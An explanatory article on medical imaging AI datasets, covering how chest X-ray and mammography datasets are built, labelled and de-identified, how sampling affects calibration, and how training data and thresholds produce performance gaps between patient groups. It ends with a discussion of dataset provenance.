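# Data quality and provenance in medical imaging AI: data linkage, dataset documentation and bias

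## How a medical imaging dataset is made

Medical imaging AI is software that takes a medical image, such as an X-ray or a scan, and estimates what it shows, for example the probability that the patient has pneumonia. Developers build it by machine learning. They collect many thousands of images, label each one with the answer the model should give, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the labels. The images, the labels and any accompanying information form a dataset. A model can learn only from what is in the dataset, including its mistakes and gaps, so how the dataset is made affects how well the model works and for which patients.

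Hospitals take most of these images to treat or screen patients, and researchers turn them into a dataset afterwards. One example is MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 chest X-rays from 65,379 patients at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) explain in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database* how they built it.

### From the scanner to a research file

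Patients who can stand for a chest X-ray usually get one picture from behind and one from the side, and these examinations supply about 66% of the images in MIMIC-CXR. For many who are too ill to stand, staff bring a portable machine and take the picture from the front, and these pictures make up another 33%. Some machines also write the side of the body, the time and sometimes the patient's name or record number into the picture, permanently replacing the pixels underneath.

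The hospital stores the image in its picture archive as a DICOM file. DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine) is the common format that lets scanners and hospital computers from different manufacturers exchange images. Each file holds the pixels and a header, a list of numbered fields for the patient's name and birth date, the hospital, the scanner's serial number, the date, and technical settings such as the tube voltage. The header supplies much of an image's metadata, the information about it other than its pixels. A radiologist then reviews the image, along with any earlier images and a short note on why the doctor ordered the new one, and dictates a report.

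Researchers select what goes into a dataset years after the images were taken. Johnson and colleagues identified every patient who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, then included all of those patients' chest X-rays from the same years, from any part of the hospital. Their dataset leaves out people who only had chest X-rays as outpatients. Other researchers select by diagnosis. The OPTIMAM database of British screening mammograms began with two centres. According to *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool*, its makers collected images from every woman screened in 2014, but for other years since 2011 they included all the women with cancer and only 25% of those without. Ward, Warren and colleagues (2023) report in *Enabling AI research, development and validation using the OPTIMAM mammography imaging database* that by January 2023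 the database held 426,629 cases, of which 17,986 (about 4%) were malignant.

Before researchers can share the files, they have to remove whatever identifies the patient. The current DICOM standard (2026) specifies whether to delete each header field, blank it, replace it with a dummy value or keep it. Its basic profile removes the name, birth date, hospital and scanner serial number. It also removes age, sex and ethnic group unless researchers choose the option to retain patient characteristics. Johnson and colleagues used the 2017 edition, with options that keep shifted dates and clean the free text, pixels and graphics, but they do not list the option for patient characteristics. Removing identifying information can therefore delete the fields needed for a later comparison between men and women. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends keeping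 technical settings, because a model that has seen only one scanner configuration may fail on images from another.

The Boston team gave every patient a random number and moved all of that patient's dates by one fixed amount, into the years 2100 to 2200. This keeps the order of a patient's X-rays and the gaps between them but hides the season, the weekday and the true year. Software then searched the pixels for text and put a black box over anything that looked like a name or a date. Two people independently checked 6,900 images and found no identifying details. In 2,238 reports, software missed 8 of 9,778 identifying words, including surnames such as Rose that are also ordinary English words. According to the DICOM standard, following its de-identification profile does not guarantee anonymity.

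Johnson and colleagues discarded a few pictures of other body parts but filtered nothing else. Some images show badly positioned patients, some have the wrong orientation in the header, and some have a black box over the anatomy. The team kept these because hospitals produce such images every day.

### Where the labels come from

At this stage the file has no label, which is the answer a model learns to predict. Developers take labels from the radiologist's report, from a new reading of the image by experts, or from what later happened to the patient.

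Most of the large public chest X-ray datasets take their labels from report text, which is the cheap option. A program searches each report for a fixed list of findings. *Designing a computer-assisted diagnosis system for cardiomegaly detection and radiology report generation* explains that, for MIMIC-CXR, the programs enter 1 where the radiologist affirmed a finding, 0 where the radiologist ruled it out, −1 where the wording is ambiguous, and nothing where the report does not mention it. The blanks are a problem because a radiologist looking for a broken rib may not mention an old scar. A developer who turns that blank into a zero then teaches the model that the scar is not there.

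Programs also misread what radiologists wrote. Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, used the language model GPT-5.4 to relabel 24,434 reports in CT-RATE, a public dataset of chest CT scans, for 18 abnormalities. The new labels matched the published ones 96.4% of the time overall, but only 79.4% of the time for lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes), which doctors look for when staging lung cancer. Radiologists reviewed 99 disputed lymphadenopathy labels and agreed with the language model on 91. Some of the published labels seem to be wrong because any mention of a small lymph node was counted as disease, and others because abbreviations or negated phrases were misread. Labels for one abnormality can thus be close to unusable even when overall agreement is 96%. Better extraction makes labels match the report more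 closely, but the report is not ground truth for the image, as Yamagishi and colleagues acknowledge.

Experts can instead label the images directly, without the program or the report, but this takes far more time. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* that two radiologists agreed less about images than about reports. At Cambridge University Hospitals, the two consultants labelled 650 chest X-rays without seeing the reports, and labelled the matching reports without seeing the X-rays. A senior colleague settled their disagreements about the images. Fytas and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two readers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. For the four most common findings, kappa ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 on the reports. On the images, it ranged from 0.15 for atelectasis,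 a partial collapse of the lung, to 0.67 for fluid around the lung.

The settled image labels often disagreed with the report labels. Of 794 findings that the readers marked as present on the image, 469 (59%) were negative in the report labels. In the other direction, 245 of 618 (40%) were positive in the report and negative on the image. The senior radiologist attributed many of the disagreements to missing clinical history. A white patch on the lung may be infection, fluid or blood, and the radiologist who wrote the original report could use the patient's history to decide between them, while the later reader had only the image. Neither set of labels is simply a corrected version of the other, and the choice between them can change how models rank. When Fytas and colleagues ranked fine-tuned models on atelectasis, the image labels and the report labels gave almost unrelated rankings.

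Labels based on later outcomes avoid the problem of readers disagreeing. *From Medical Records to AI-Ready Datasets* (Anghel, Anghel and colleagues, 2026) rates a diagnosis from tissue under the microscope, or from expert consensus, as much more reliable than one inferred from an administrative code. But biopsy results exist only for patients whom doctors chose to biopsy, and confirming a label of "no cancer" takes follow-up. Breast screening programmes count interval cancers, which *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) defines as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last one. A dataset that ended on the day of screening would list women with these cancers as healthy. In the paper's trial of 105,934 women, the interval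 cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026).

A label based on a patient's outcome can also be correct for the patient but not match what the image shows. *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer* used earlier mammograms, reported as normal at the time, from women who later turned out to have cancer. Some showed signs that a reader could find in hindsight. If the rest are labelled "cancer", a model is trained to find something that no reader can point to.

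Pathology results and cancer registers are usually stored in different computer systems from the images. Data linkage means joining records about the same person that are held in different places. It allows a mammogram from one clinic to be labelled with a diagnosis from another, but a wrong match can give the image the wrong label.

### Splitting the data and scoring the model

Developers next divide the dataset into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, which they hold back to estimate how the model will do on new patients. Many also keep a validation set for choosing between versions of the model. They have to divide the data by patient. MIMIC-CXR has nearly six images per person on average, so a random split by image would put many of the same patients in both the training and test sets, and the model could score well by recognising their ribs or pacemakers. Overlap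 between training and test data that makes a model look better than it is is called data leakage. *Impact of multi-source data augmentation on performance of convolutional neural networks* used mammograms of 23,264 patients at Emory University, split 60:20:20 with no patient in more than one part. Duplicate images in supposedly separate datasets also cause leakage.

The usual scores are calculated from counts. In the invented example below, a screening service examines 8,000 women, 80 of whom have breast cancer, and a model flags some of the 8,000 for further tests. The last column includes only a quarter of the women without cancer, following OPTIMAM's rule for most years.

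| | Women with cancer | Women without cancer (all) | Women without cancer (a quarter kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 64 | 396 | 99 |
| Model does not flag | 16 | 7,524 | 1,881 |
| Total | 80 | 7,920 | 1,980 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, here 64 of 80, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag, here 7,524 of 7,920, or 95%. Both stay the same in the last column, but prevalence, the share of all patients who have the disease, rises from 1% (80 of 8,000) to 3.9% (80 of 2,060). The chance that a flagged woman has cancer rises with it, from 14% (64 of 460) to 39% (64 of 163).

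A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 14 in 100 women assigned a 14% risk have cancer. A model trained on the reduced set will tend to give the flagged group a risk near 39%, which overstates their risk in an ordinary clinic almost threefold, although sensitivity and specificity look as good as before. Developers who know the sampling rule can easily correct this. The reduced set has 64 flagged women with cancer and 99 without, and multiplying the 99 by four gives 396, which brings the risk back to 14%. Developers who received the files without the rule cannot make this correction.

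Prevalence differs between real datasets too, even when they use the same list of labels. *Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph* uses training images from two public datasets, MIMIC-CXR and Stanford's CheXpert. The label "no finding" applied to 33.3% of the training images from MIMIC-CXR and 8.85% of those from CheXpert.

### Data quality

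Data quality is the fitness of data for a stated purpose. In *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine*, Schwabe, Becker and colleagues (2024) reviewed 120 papers on data quality and based their framework on this idea, so they judge a dataset only for a specified use. Of the many parts of data quality they list, five matter most for imaging.

- Accuracy: recorded values are close to the real ones. A header that gives the wrong orientation for an X-ray fails here.
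- Completeness: the values are there at all.
- Consistency: the same thing appears in the same form, without contradictions. A column that mixes "m" and "male" breaks the first condition, and an abnormal scan of a kidney that the patient had already donated breaks the second.
- Coverage of the intended patients: each relevant group is present, both with and without the disease. Schwabe and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which everyone between 20 and 40 is healthy, although people of that age do get the disease.
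- Correct labels, with all the difficulties described above.

A dataset can do well on one measure of quality and badly on another. In *A Multi-Dimensional Framework for Data Quality Assurance in Cancer Imaging Repositories*, Tsave, Kosvyra and colleagues (2025) checked INCISIVE, a European repository for four cancers. More than 91% of the images matched their clinical records correctly in every group, but completeness ranged from about 35% to 68%. This was partly because the team's intended use required images from at least one time point after diagnosis, and many patients had none. Those records are incomplete for a model that tracks response to treatment, but the missing follow-up may not matter for a model that only has to find the tumour in the first scan.

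### Quality and provenance

Provenance is the record of where data came from and what people did to them while building a dataset. Schwabe and colleagues treat traceability as one part of quality, under the credibility of a source. It is useful to keep quality and provenance separate, because either can be poor when the other is good.

A developer might download 5,000 sharp chest X-rays whose labels three radiologists have checked and found correct. If nobody recorded where or when the X-rays were taken or how the patients were chosen, the developer cannot tell whether the patients were adults or children, whether the sick and the healthy came from different hospitals, or whether some of the X-rays are already in the test set. No one can then say which patients a model trained on these images should work for.

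MIMIC-CXR's makers, by contrast, documented its source, selection and processing, but its labels are still doubtful. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence (2025)*, two board-certified radiologists compared the public labels with the images in a sample of 120 from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. The sample is small, and some of the disagreement must come from the difference Fytas and colleagues found between reading a report and reading an image. Even with a generous allowance for that, many labels look wrong. Because each image comes with its original report, other researchers can label it again.

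Dataset documentation is a written or machine-readable account of a dataset's origin, contents, processing and limits. People who did not help build the dataset can use the documentation to learn, for example, which patients its makers left out and how they obtained the labels.

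## What bias means, and how training data cause it

Even with good documentation, a model can work better for some patients than for others. People often call this bias, but they use the word for other things too. Paul Yi, a radiologist at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, says researchers have not agreed on a statistical definition of bias (*Radiologists Share Tips to Prevent AI Bias*, Radiological Society of North America, 2025).

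### Three meanings of bias

In statistics, bias is a systematic error in an estimate, one that would remain if researchers repeated the study many times and averaged the results. To dataset builders, bias is a distortion in the data. *Machine learning for medical imaging* defines it as a difference between the training data and the data to which hospitals apply the model. In fairness research, bias means that a model performs worse for one group of patients, or harms them more. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the word for any difference in performance against or in favour of a subgroup.

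A breast screening service could have any one of these problems without the other two. Suppose its model wrongly flags 20% of healthy women in each of two ethnic groups, and the service tests it on a fair sample of 100 healthy women from each. By luck, the results might be 17% and 23%. If an evaluator always subtracts the lower figure from the higher, the reported gap is never negative, so chance differences don't cancel out over many tests. The average reported gap would be about 4.5 percentage points, although the true gap is zero. The estimate is wrong even though the sample is fair and the model works equally well for both groups. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) measured this error in MIMIC-CXR in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. When they compared four racial groups, chance alone would typically produce a gap of 3.8 false alarms per 100 X-rays.

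Now suppose the service builds its training set by OPTIMAM's rule, keeping every woman with cancer but only a quarter of the others. The dataset then over-represents cancer, but developers who know the rule can correct for this. The rule ignores age and ethnicity, so it does not favour any group.

A model can also be less accurate for one group of patients when its training data and the estimates of its accuracy are sound. Dense breast tissue makes mammography less accurate, as Parkar, Offiah and colleagues (2025) note in *Inequity in imaging*, a statement from a subcommittee of the European Society of Radiology. Even if the training data match the clinic's patients, a model might find 85% of cancers in women with fatty breasts and 65% in women with dense breasts. Careful testing would measure both rates correctly, but the model would still miss a larger share of cancers in women with dense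 breasts.

"Gap" is a clearer word than "bias" for a difference in performance between groups, and it leaves the cause open. Lotfinia and colleagues caution that a statistically significant difference in their own results does not establish what caused it or show that a model is unfair.

### Ranking and thresholds

Most imaging models give each image a score, and the hospital chooses a decision threshold above which the model flags the patient. The model can perform worse for one group of patients because it ranks them badly, or because the threshold does not suit their scores.

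Researchers measure ranking with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which some papers call AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen image with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Researchers measure the effect of the threshold with sensitivity and the false positive rate, which is the share of people without the disease whom the model flags.

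In the invented example below, each group has 100 ill and 100 healthy patients. The model ranks patients equally well within each group but gives everyone in group B a slightly lower score.

| | Group A | Group B, same threshold | Group B, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Ill patients flagged | 80 | 65 | 80 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 20 | 10 | 20 |

At the shared threshold, the model misses 35 ill patients in group B and 20 in group A. It also raises fewer false alarms in group B. The hospital can fix both differences by lowering the threshold for group B, without retraining the model. If the AUROC for group B were lower, a new threshold would usually not be enough, and developers would need a better model.

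### Too few patients from a group

Training reduces the average error over all the images, so a small group of patients has little influence on the model. If that group's images look different from the rest, the model may never learn to interpret them properly.

*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known early experiment on how training data cause bias. The researchers used ChestX-ray14, a public dataset of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health with labels for 14 diseases. They built training sets with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images from women. Every set had the same number of images, and the male and female images included equal numbers of cases of each disease, so only the sex ratio changed. They repeated this with 20 random splits and tested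 each model on men and women separately.

Models trained only on images of men had a lower AUROC for women than models trained only on images of women, and the reverse was true for men. When 25% of the training images were of women, the average AUROC for women was still significantly lower than with an even mix. Models trained on an even mix did about as well for each sex as models trained on that sex alone. The pattern was the same with two other network designs and with a second dataset, CheXpert. Because the researchers set the sex ratio, this is good evidence that sex imbalance in training data can cause a performance gap between men and women.

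The evidence is weaker that imbalance causes the gaps in today's chest X-ray models. Women supply 43.5% of the images in ChestX-ray14 and about 40% of those in CheXpert, much closer to balance than the ratios that harmed performance. Other groups are far scarcer, with Asian patients accounting for about 3% of the MIMIC-CXR images with a recorded ethnicity. Data are also geographically uneven. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* cites a review of papers from 2015 to 2019 whose data came largely from California, Massachusetts and New York, with none from 34 states.

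Later studies suggest that the effect of unequal numbers of training images from each group depends on how much data there is. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) describes a marketed skin cancer classifier trained mostly on images from men. It showed no significant difference between the sexes on a balanced test set, possibly because the training set was so large. When data are scarce, adding images for the group with worse results can help. *FairGen* (2026) used synthetic images for this, and in one comparison the AUROC for men, who had the worse results, rose from 0.71 to 0.74. The gap between groups narrowed mainly because the worse results improved, not because the better ones declined.

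### Labels that are wrong more often for one group

If doctors or labelling software miss a disease more often in one group, a model that learns from their labels will tend to miss it more often in that group too. Data linkage can have the same effect if it fails to match images to diagnoses more often in one group than in another.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suspected that label errors of this kind caused the gaps they reported in 2021. They trained a standard network on MIMIC-CXR, on CheXpert, on ChestX-ray14, and on all three together, a pool of 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. They counted how often the model assigned "no finding" to patients whose own labels listed a disease. They called this underdiagnosis, because a triage system would send such patients to the back of the queue.

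In MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Hispanic women had a higher rate than White women. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert and in the pooled data, so pooling did not remove the gap. In ChestX-ray14, rates were higher for men and patients over 80, but the test set had only 37 images labelled "no finding" from patients over 80.

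The groups in which the model missed more illness generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the model was wrongly declaring these patients healthy, rather than simply making more errors of every kind. That is a reasonable reading, but a shift in scores like the one in the table above would produce the same pattern, whatever its cause. They had good reason to suspect the labels. Software had extracted them from radiologists' reports, nobody had checked its accuracy by subgroup, and doctors are known to underdiagnose chronic lung disease more often in Black patients. But the study did not change any labels, so it could not show that they were the cause.

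*Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) took a task with labels assumed to be correct, grading breast density on mammograms, and corrupted 30% of the labels in one direction. The damage depended on the size of the affected subgroup and, separately, on how easily a model could use the images to tell the subgroups apart. A model that can recognise the subgroup with the bad labels can learn a wrong rule for that subgroup alone; otherwise, the bad labels affect everyone. Choosing a threshold with the corrupted labels could make the damage worse for one subgroup or for all. The subgroups in this experiment differed in imaging hardware, so it is not clear how large the effect would be for subgroups defined by age or ethnicity.

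### Different diseases and different images

Groups can also differ in which diseases they have and in how staff take their images. For chest X-rays, the important difference is whether the image is taken from behind or from the front, as it is for many patients who are too ill to stand. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* compared the two views in 112,104 X-rays from ChestX-ray14. The odds of a label for consolidation, a solid-looking patch of lung, were more than three times as high for X-rays taken from the front, even after adjustment for age and sex. Part of the reason must be that patients X-rayed from the front are sicker, and part may be that the view changes how the image looks.

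The share of X-rays taken from the front also differs by race. In the X-rays counted for *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), it was 75.9% for White patients, 72.1% for Asian patients, 68.9% for Black patients and 66.1% for Hispanic patients. A model that has learned to associate this view with illness will therefore tend to score White patients higher and Hispanic patients lower, and at a shared threshold it will miss more illness in Hispanic patients. Lotfinia and colleagues found roughly this pattern in MIMIC-CXR, where White patients had the highest false positive rate in 75 of 117 models and Hispanic patients had the lowest in 89.

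In 2024 Lotter tested a remedy based on this idea. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, he chose a separate threshold for each X-ray view, which reduced the underdiagnosis gap between racial groups. This method requires knowing the view, not the patient's race. But the view explains only part of the difference between racial groups. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared racial groups within the same hospital and view, false positive rates still differed significantly in 102 of 117 models, and in 88 when they also held age constant.

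### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a chest drain, because doctors had already started treatment. A model can score well by detecting the drain and then miss the condition in untreated patients. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tests for this by comparing six models on X-rays with and without drains.

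A model can use the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes models for pneumonia and COVID-19 that had learned to recognise where an X-ray came from. According to the RSNA article, one clue is the marker that technicians place on the image to show left or right. If one hospital treats more pneumonia than another, a model can improve its score by recognising the hospital without reading the lungs. Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, reviewed 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024 and concluded that most machine learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them.

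A model could also use a patient's race, age or sex as a shortcut if it can detect it in the image. Radiologists thought detecting race was almost impossible until Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) published *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. They trained models on public and private datasets to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, and performance remained high at hospitals that had not supplied training data.

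They then tested possible explanations. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and disease labels alone with at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Hiding the bones made little difference. In most cases one ninth of the image was enough to predict race, and prediction was better than chance even when they shrank the image to 4 by 4 pixels. No single feature explained the result, so developers cannot simply crop or blur the information away.

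Researchers still disagree about what the models detect. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports an attempt to repeat the X-ray result with ultrasound videos of the heart. Models predicted age and sex well at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and generalised poorly. The paper attributes the models' limited success in predicting race to other characteristics that vary with it. Both results may be right, since X-rays and ultrasound record different things. Neither shows that a model trained to find disease uses race.

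### Corrections that fail at new hospitals

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR to detect disease, covering every combination of four labels, four attributes, six training methods, twelve settings and three random starts. They then froze each model and measured how well a simple classifier could predict the patient's attributes from the model's internal features.

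Models whose features contained more demographic information had larger gaps between demographic groups. For the "no finding" label, the correlation between how well the features predicted age and the size of the gap between age groups was 0.82. For the label for fluid around the lung, the same correlation for race was 0.71. These correlations suggest that models use demographic shortcuts but do not prove it, since a model may contain information that it does not use.

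Yang and colleagues then tried several corrections. Some gave more weight to under-represented groups, and others penalised the model for keeping information about a patient's group. These worked within MIMIC-CXR. The standard models missed enlarged heart at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some corrected models closed that gap with almost the same overall AUROC, although the fairer models were worse calibrated on some labels.

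The corrections did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. In five of the 16 combinations of label and attribute that Yang and colleagues examined, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. One model trained on Stanford's CheXpert dataset missed illness at nearly the same rate in men and women there. In Boston the gap was 3.2 percentage points, because the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and only 0.8 for men. Choosing the model whose features contained the least demographic information worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital. A hospital that buys a model found to be fair elsewhere therefore still has to test it on its own patients.

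### Foundation models

Much of the field has since moved to foundation models. Developers first train a large model, called an encoder, to turn images into lists of numbers, usually without a particular disease in mind, and then fit a small classifier for each task. A single encoder may end up in many products, so a fault in it could spread widely. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) summarises earlier work that found foundation models can contain more information about protected characteristics than models trained for one task.

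*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) examined a model trained on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. The model underdiagnosed marginalised groups in five chest X-ray datasets, and its gaps between groups were larger than those of radiologists. In MIMIC-CXR, the share of ill patients it classified as healthy differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

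In the most thorough study so far, Lotfinia and colleagues asked whether such gaps come from how models rank cases or from the threshold. They fitted classifiers for 13 chest findings to each of nine public encoders, and gave each of the resulting 117 models a single threshold for all patients. Their statistical test used patients rather than images as its unit, because X-rays of the same person are not independent. When they shuffled race at random among patients, a test that used images as its unit found a statistically significant difference in false positive rates 52% of the time, compared with 5% for their own test.

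No model had a significant racial difference in AUROC within either of the two hospitals that record race. False positive rates, however, differed between racial groups in 107 of the 117 models in Boston and 54 at Stanford. The typical gap between the highest and lowest group was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays in Boston and 6 at Stanford. Among Boston patients under 40, the typical model detected a finding in 70 of 100 X-rays that showed it for White patients and 50 of 100 for Hispanic patients, and it raised about half as many false alarms for Hispanic patients. The table above shows the same pattern, and Lotfinia and colleagues advise hospitals to examine the threshold before retraining a model.

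When the researchers pooled the hospitals' data, 40 of the 117 models appeared to have a racial difference in AUROC. These differences disappeared within each hospital, because they came from the racial groups being drawn from the hospitals in different proportions. An evaluator who did not know where each image came from would have misidentified their cause. For age, by contrast, AUROC differed significantly between groups in 64 models, so a new threshold would not be enough to correct the difference.

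The evidence for equal ranking is weaker than the evidence for unequal thresholds. When the researchers deliberately degraded one group's scores to create an AUROC gap of about 0.04, their test detected it only a quarter of the time, so smaller ranking gaps could easily be present. They also did not try new thresholds. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that with group-specific thresholds, the number of thresholds multiplies with each added attribute, small groups give unreliable estimates, and people may describe their own race differently at different times.

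### Is a balanced dataset unbiased?

A dataset with equal numbers from each group may still be biased. Many people conclude otherwise from the common view, stated by Parkar and colleagues, that a tool trained on data skewed towards one group will perform better for that group than for others. That conclusion depends on four assumptions, and there is evidence against each of them.

Models do not always perform better for groups with more training images. The results of Larrazabal and colleagues support this link for sex, but other comparisons do not. In tests for *FairLLaVA* (2026), which concerns models that write radiology reports, White patients were the largest racial group in MIMIC-CXR but never had the best results. Black patients, with fewer than half as many images, almost always did. Lotfinia and colleagues tested balance directly by pretraining some encoders on equal numbers of X-rays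 from five racial categories. The typical racial gap in false positive rates was 9.6 points with these encoders, 8.9 points with encoders pretrained on the natural mix, and 9.3 points with an untrained encoder whose weights were random. This is strong evidence that the encoder's training data do not create the gap. It is weaker evidence against balance in general, because the researchers trained the final classifiers on the natural mix in every case.

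The conclusion also depends on the groups differing only in number. Collecting 10,000 X-rays from each group would not correct other differences that could exist between them, such as a higher share of X-rays taken from the front in one group, more missed diagnoses in the labels of another, or different rates of disease in all of them.

A third assumption is that the recorded groups are the ones that matter. A dataset of 500 women and 500 men, with 500 Black and 500 White people, looks balanced, but it could consist of 450 Black women, 50 Black men, 50 White women and 450 White men. Developers can balance the combinations too, but each combination soon contains very few people. Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, argue that the important groups may not be in the records. They trained models to perform evenly across groups found from the appearance of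 the images, without demographic labels. On their own benchmark, this also gave state-of-the-art fairness results for demographic groups.

Finally, the argument assumes that a dataset balanced in one place will give fair results in another. The main evidence against this comes from experiments by Yang and colleagues, in which models whose gaps had closed in Boston could still have large gaps elsewhere.

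Balancing a dataset is still worth doing when a group is scarce and its images look different from those of other groups. But it addresses only one kind of distortion and gives the developer little information about the others.

### Real differences and faulty test labels

Lotfinia and colleagues summarise two arguments that a measured gap between groups may not be caused by the model. Bernhardt and colleagues argued that underdiagnosis is hard to study because groups differ in disease prevalence and label quality. Mukherjee and colleagues argued that researchers must account for confounding factors, such as age, before they attribute a difference to group membership. For example, if patients in one group come to hospital later, their disease will be more advanced and easier to see, so the model will find more of it even if the training data are perfect.

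Researchers can test whether differences between patients explain a gap by comparing similar patients. Within hospitals, the false positive rate differed between insurance groups in 116 of the 117 models that Lotfinia and colleagues tested, but in only 18 once they compared patients of similar ages. People on Medicare are older because this US public insurance mainly covers those over 65. The racial gap mostly remained when they compared patients of similar ages, so researchers have to check each case.

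Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reply instead that the cause does not matter to the patient. If a model misses more illness in Black patients because the disease is rarer among them, those patients still go without treatment. The harm is the same whatever the cause, but the cause determines the remedy. If a disease is more common in one group, it is also mathematically impossible for an imperfect model to give both groups the same rate of missed cases, the same rate of false alarms and the same chance that a result is correct, all at once. Somebody has to decide which of these matters most for each use. Yang and colleagues add that it would be wrong to remove every trace of an attribute that affects risk, as sex does for breast cancer.

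Faulty test labels are a harder problem, because they can hide a performance gap between groups as well as create one. Suppose 100 patients in a group have a disease, and the radiologists' reports mention it for only 80. A model that copies the reports will flag those 80, so its measured sensitivity will be 100%, although its true sensitivity is 80%. A better model that finds all 100 will seem to raise 20 false alarms. If the reports for another group are complete, an evaluator will see no gap between the groups with the first model, but will see extra false alarms in the first group with the better model.

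Comparing patients of the same age at the same hospital does not solve this. In their chest X-ray tests, Lotfinia and colleagues counted a finding as absent when the labels did not mention it, so some of the racial difference in false positives could come from differences in how fully radiologists wrote their reports. Settling the question would require labels that do not depend on the reports, such as a fresh reading by several experts or a later diagnosis, though both have the weaknesses described earlier.

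## Provenance: tracing where images came from

To compare patients within one hospital, an evaluator has to know which hospital took each image. Many public datasets do not include this information, often because their makers copied the images from another dataset and never had it.

### Data origin and source dataset

The provenance of a dataset includes its data origin and any source datasets. The data origin is the event or setting that first produced the data, such as routine care in a named hospital. A source dataset is an existing dataset that someone uses, in whole or in part, to build a new one.

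MIMIC-CXR-JPG illustrates the difference between a source dataset and a data origin. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) explains that the dataset comes entirely from MIMIC-CXR. It has the same X-rays in a simpler file format, plus labels taken from the radiologists' reports. Its source dataset is therefore MIMIC-CXR, and its data origin is the X-ray examinations at the Boston hospital. PhysioNet is the website that hosts both datasets, so it is neither the source dataset nor the data origin.

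Suppose a research group picks 5,000 pneumonia images from MIMIC-CXR-JPG, shrinks them and gives the result a new name. The source dataset of this third dataset is MIMIC-CXR-JPG, but its data origin is still the Boston hospital. Each round of copying changes the source dataset but not the origin. A developer who pools all three datasets has those 5,000 X-rays three times and could not tell this from the datasets' names.

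Labels have a provenance of their own, and any mistake in the labels of MIMIC-CXR-JPG passes into every dataset built from it.

Brain imaging researchers worked on recording such chains well before medical AI took off. *Towards structured sharing of raw and derived neuroimaging data across existing resources* (2012) describes PROV, a general provenance standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. Functional brain scans were a main test case in the work that led to it, because researchers process them through many steps. PROV represents provenance as a graph in which activities connect their inputs to their outputs. *HuBMAP Data Portal* (2025) describes an archive of data on healthy human tissue that uses this approach. Its graph runs from the donor to the tissue sample to the dataset, and it distinguishes data measured on a sample from data produced by processing another dataset.

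### Why a citation or a DOI does not establish origin

Most authors document their data by citing a paper or giving a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that links to a published item. A DOI identifies a release, but the images in it may not be new, and the hospital that took them may be unknown.

Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, give several examples of overlap between public CT datasets. LiTS, a benchmark for outlining liver tumours, overlaps with the liver task of the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a competition with its own paper. A developer who cites both correctly may still count the same patients twice. CT-ORG, a dataset for outlining several organs, contains scans from LiTS but has its own DOI, so someone who follows that DOI still has to find out where the scans came from.

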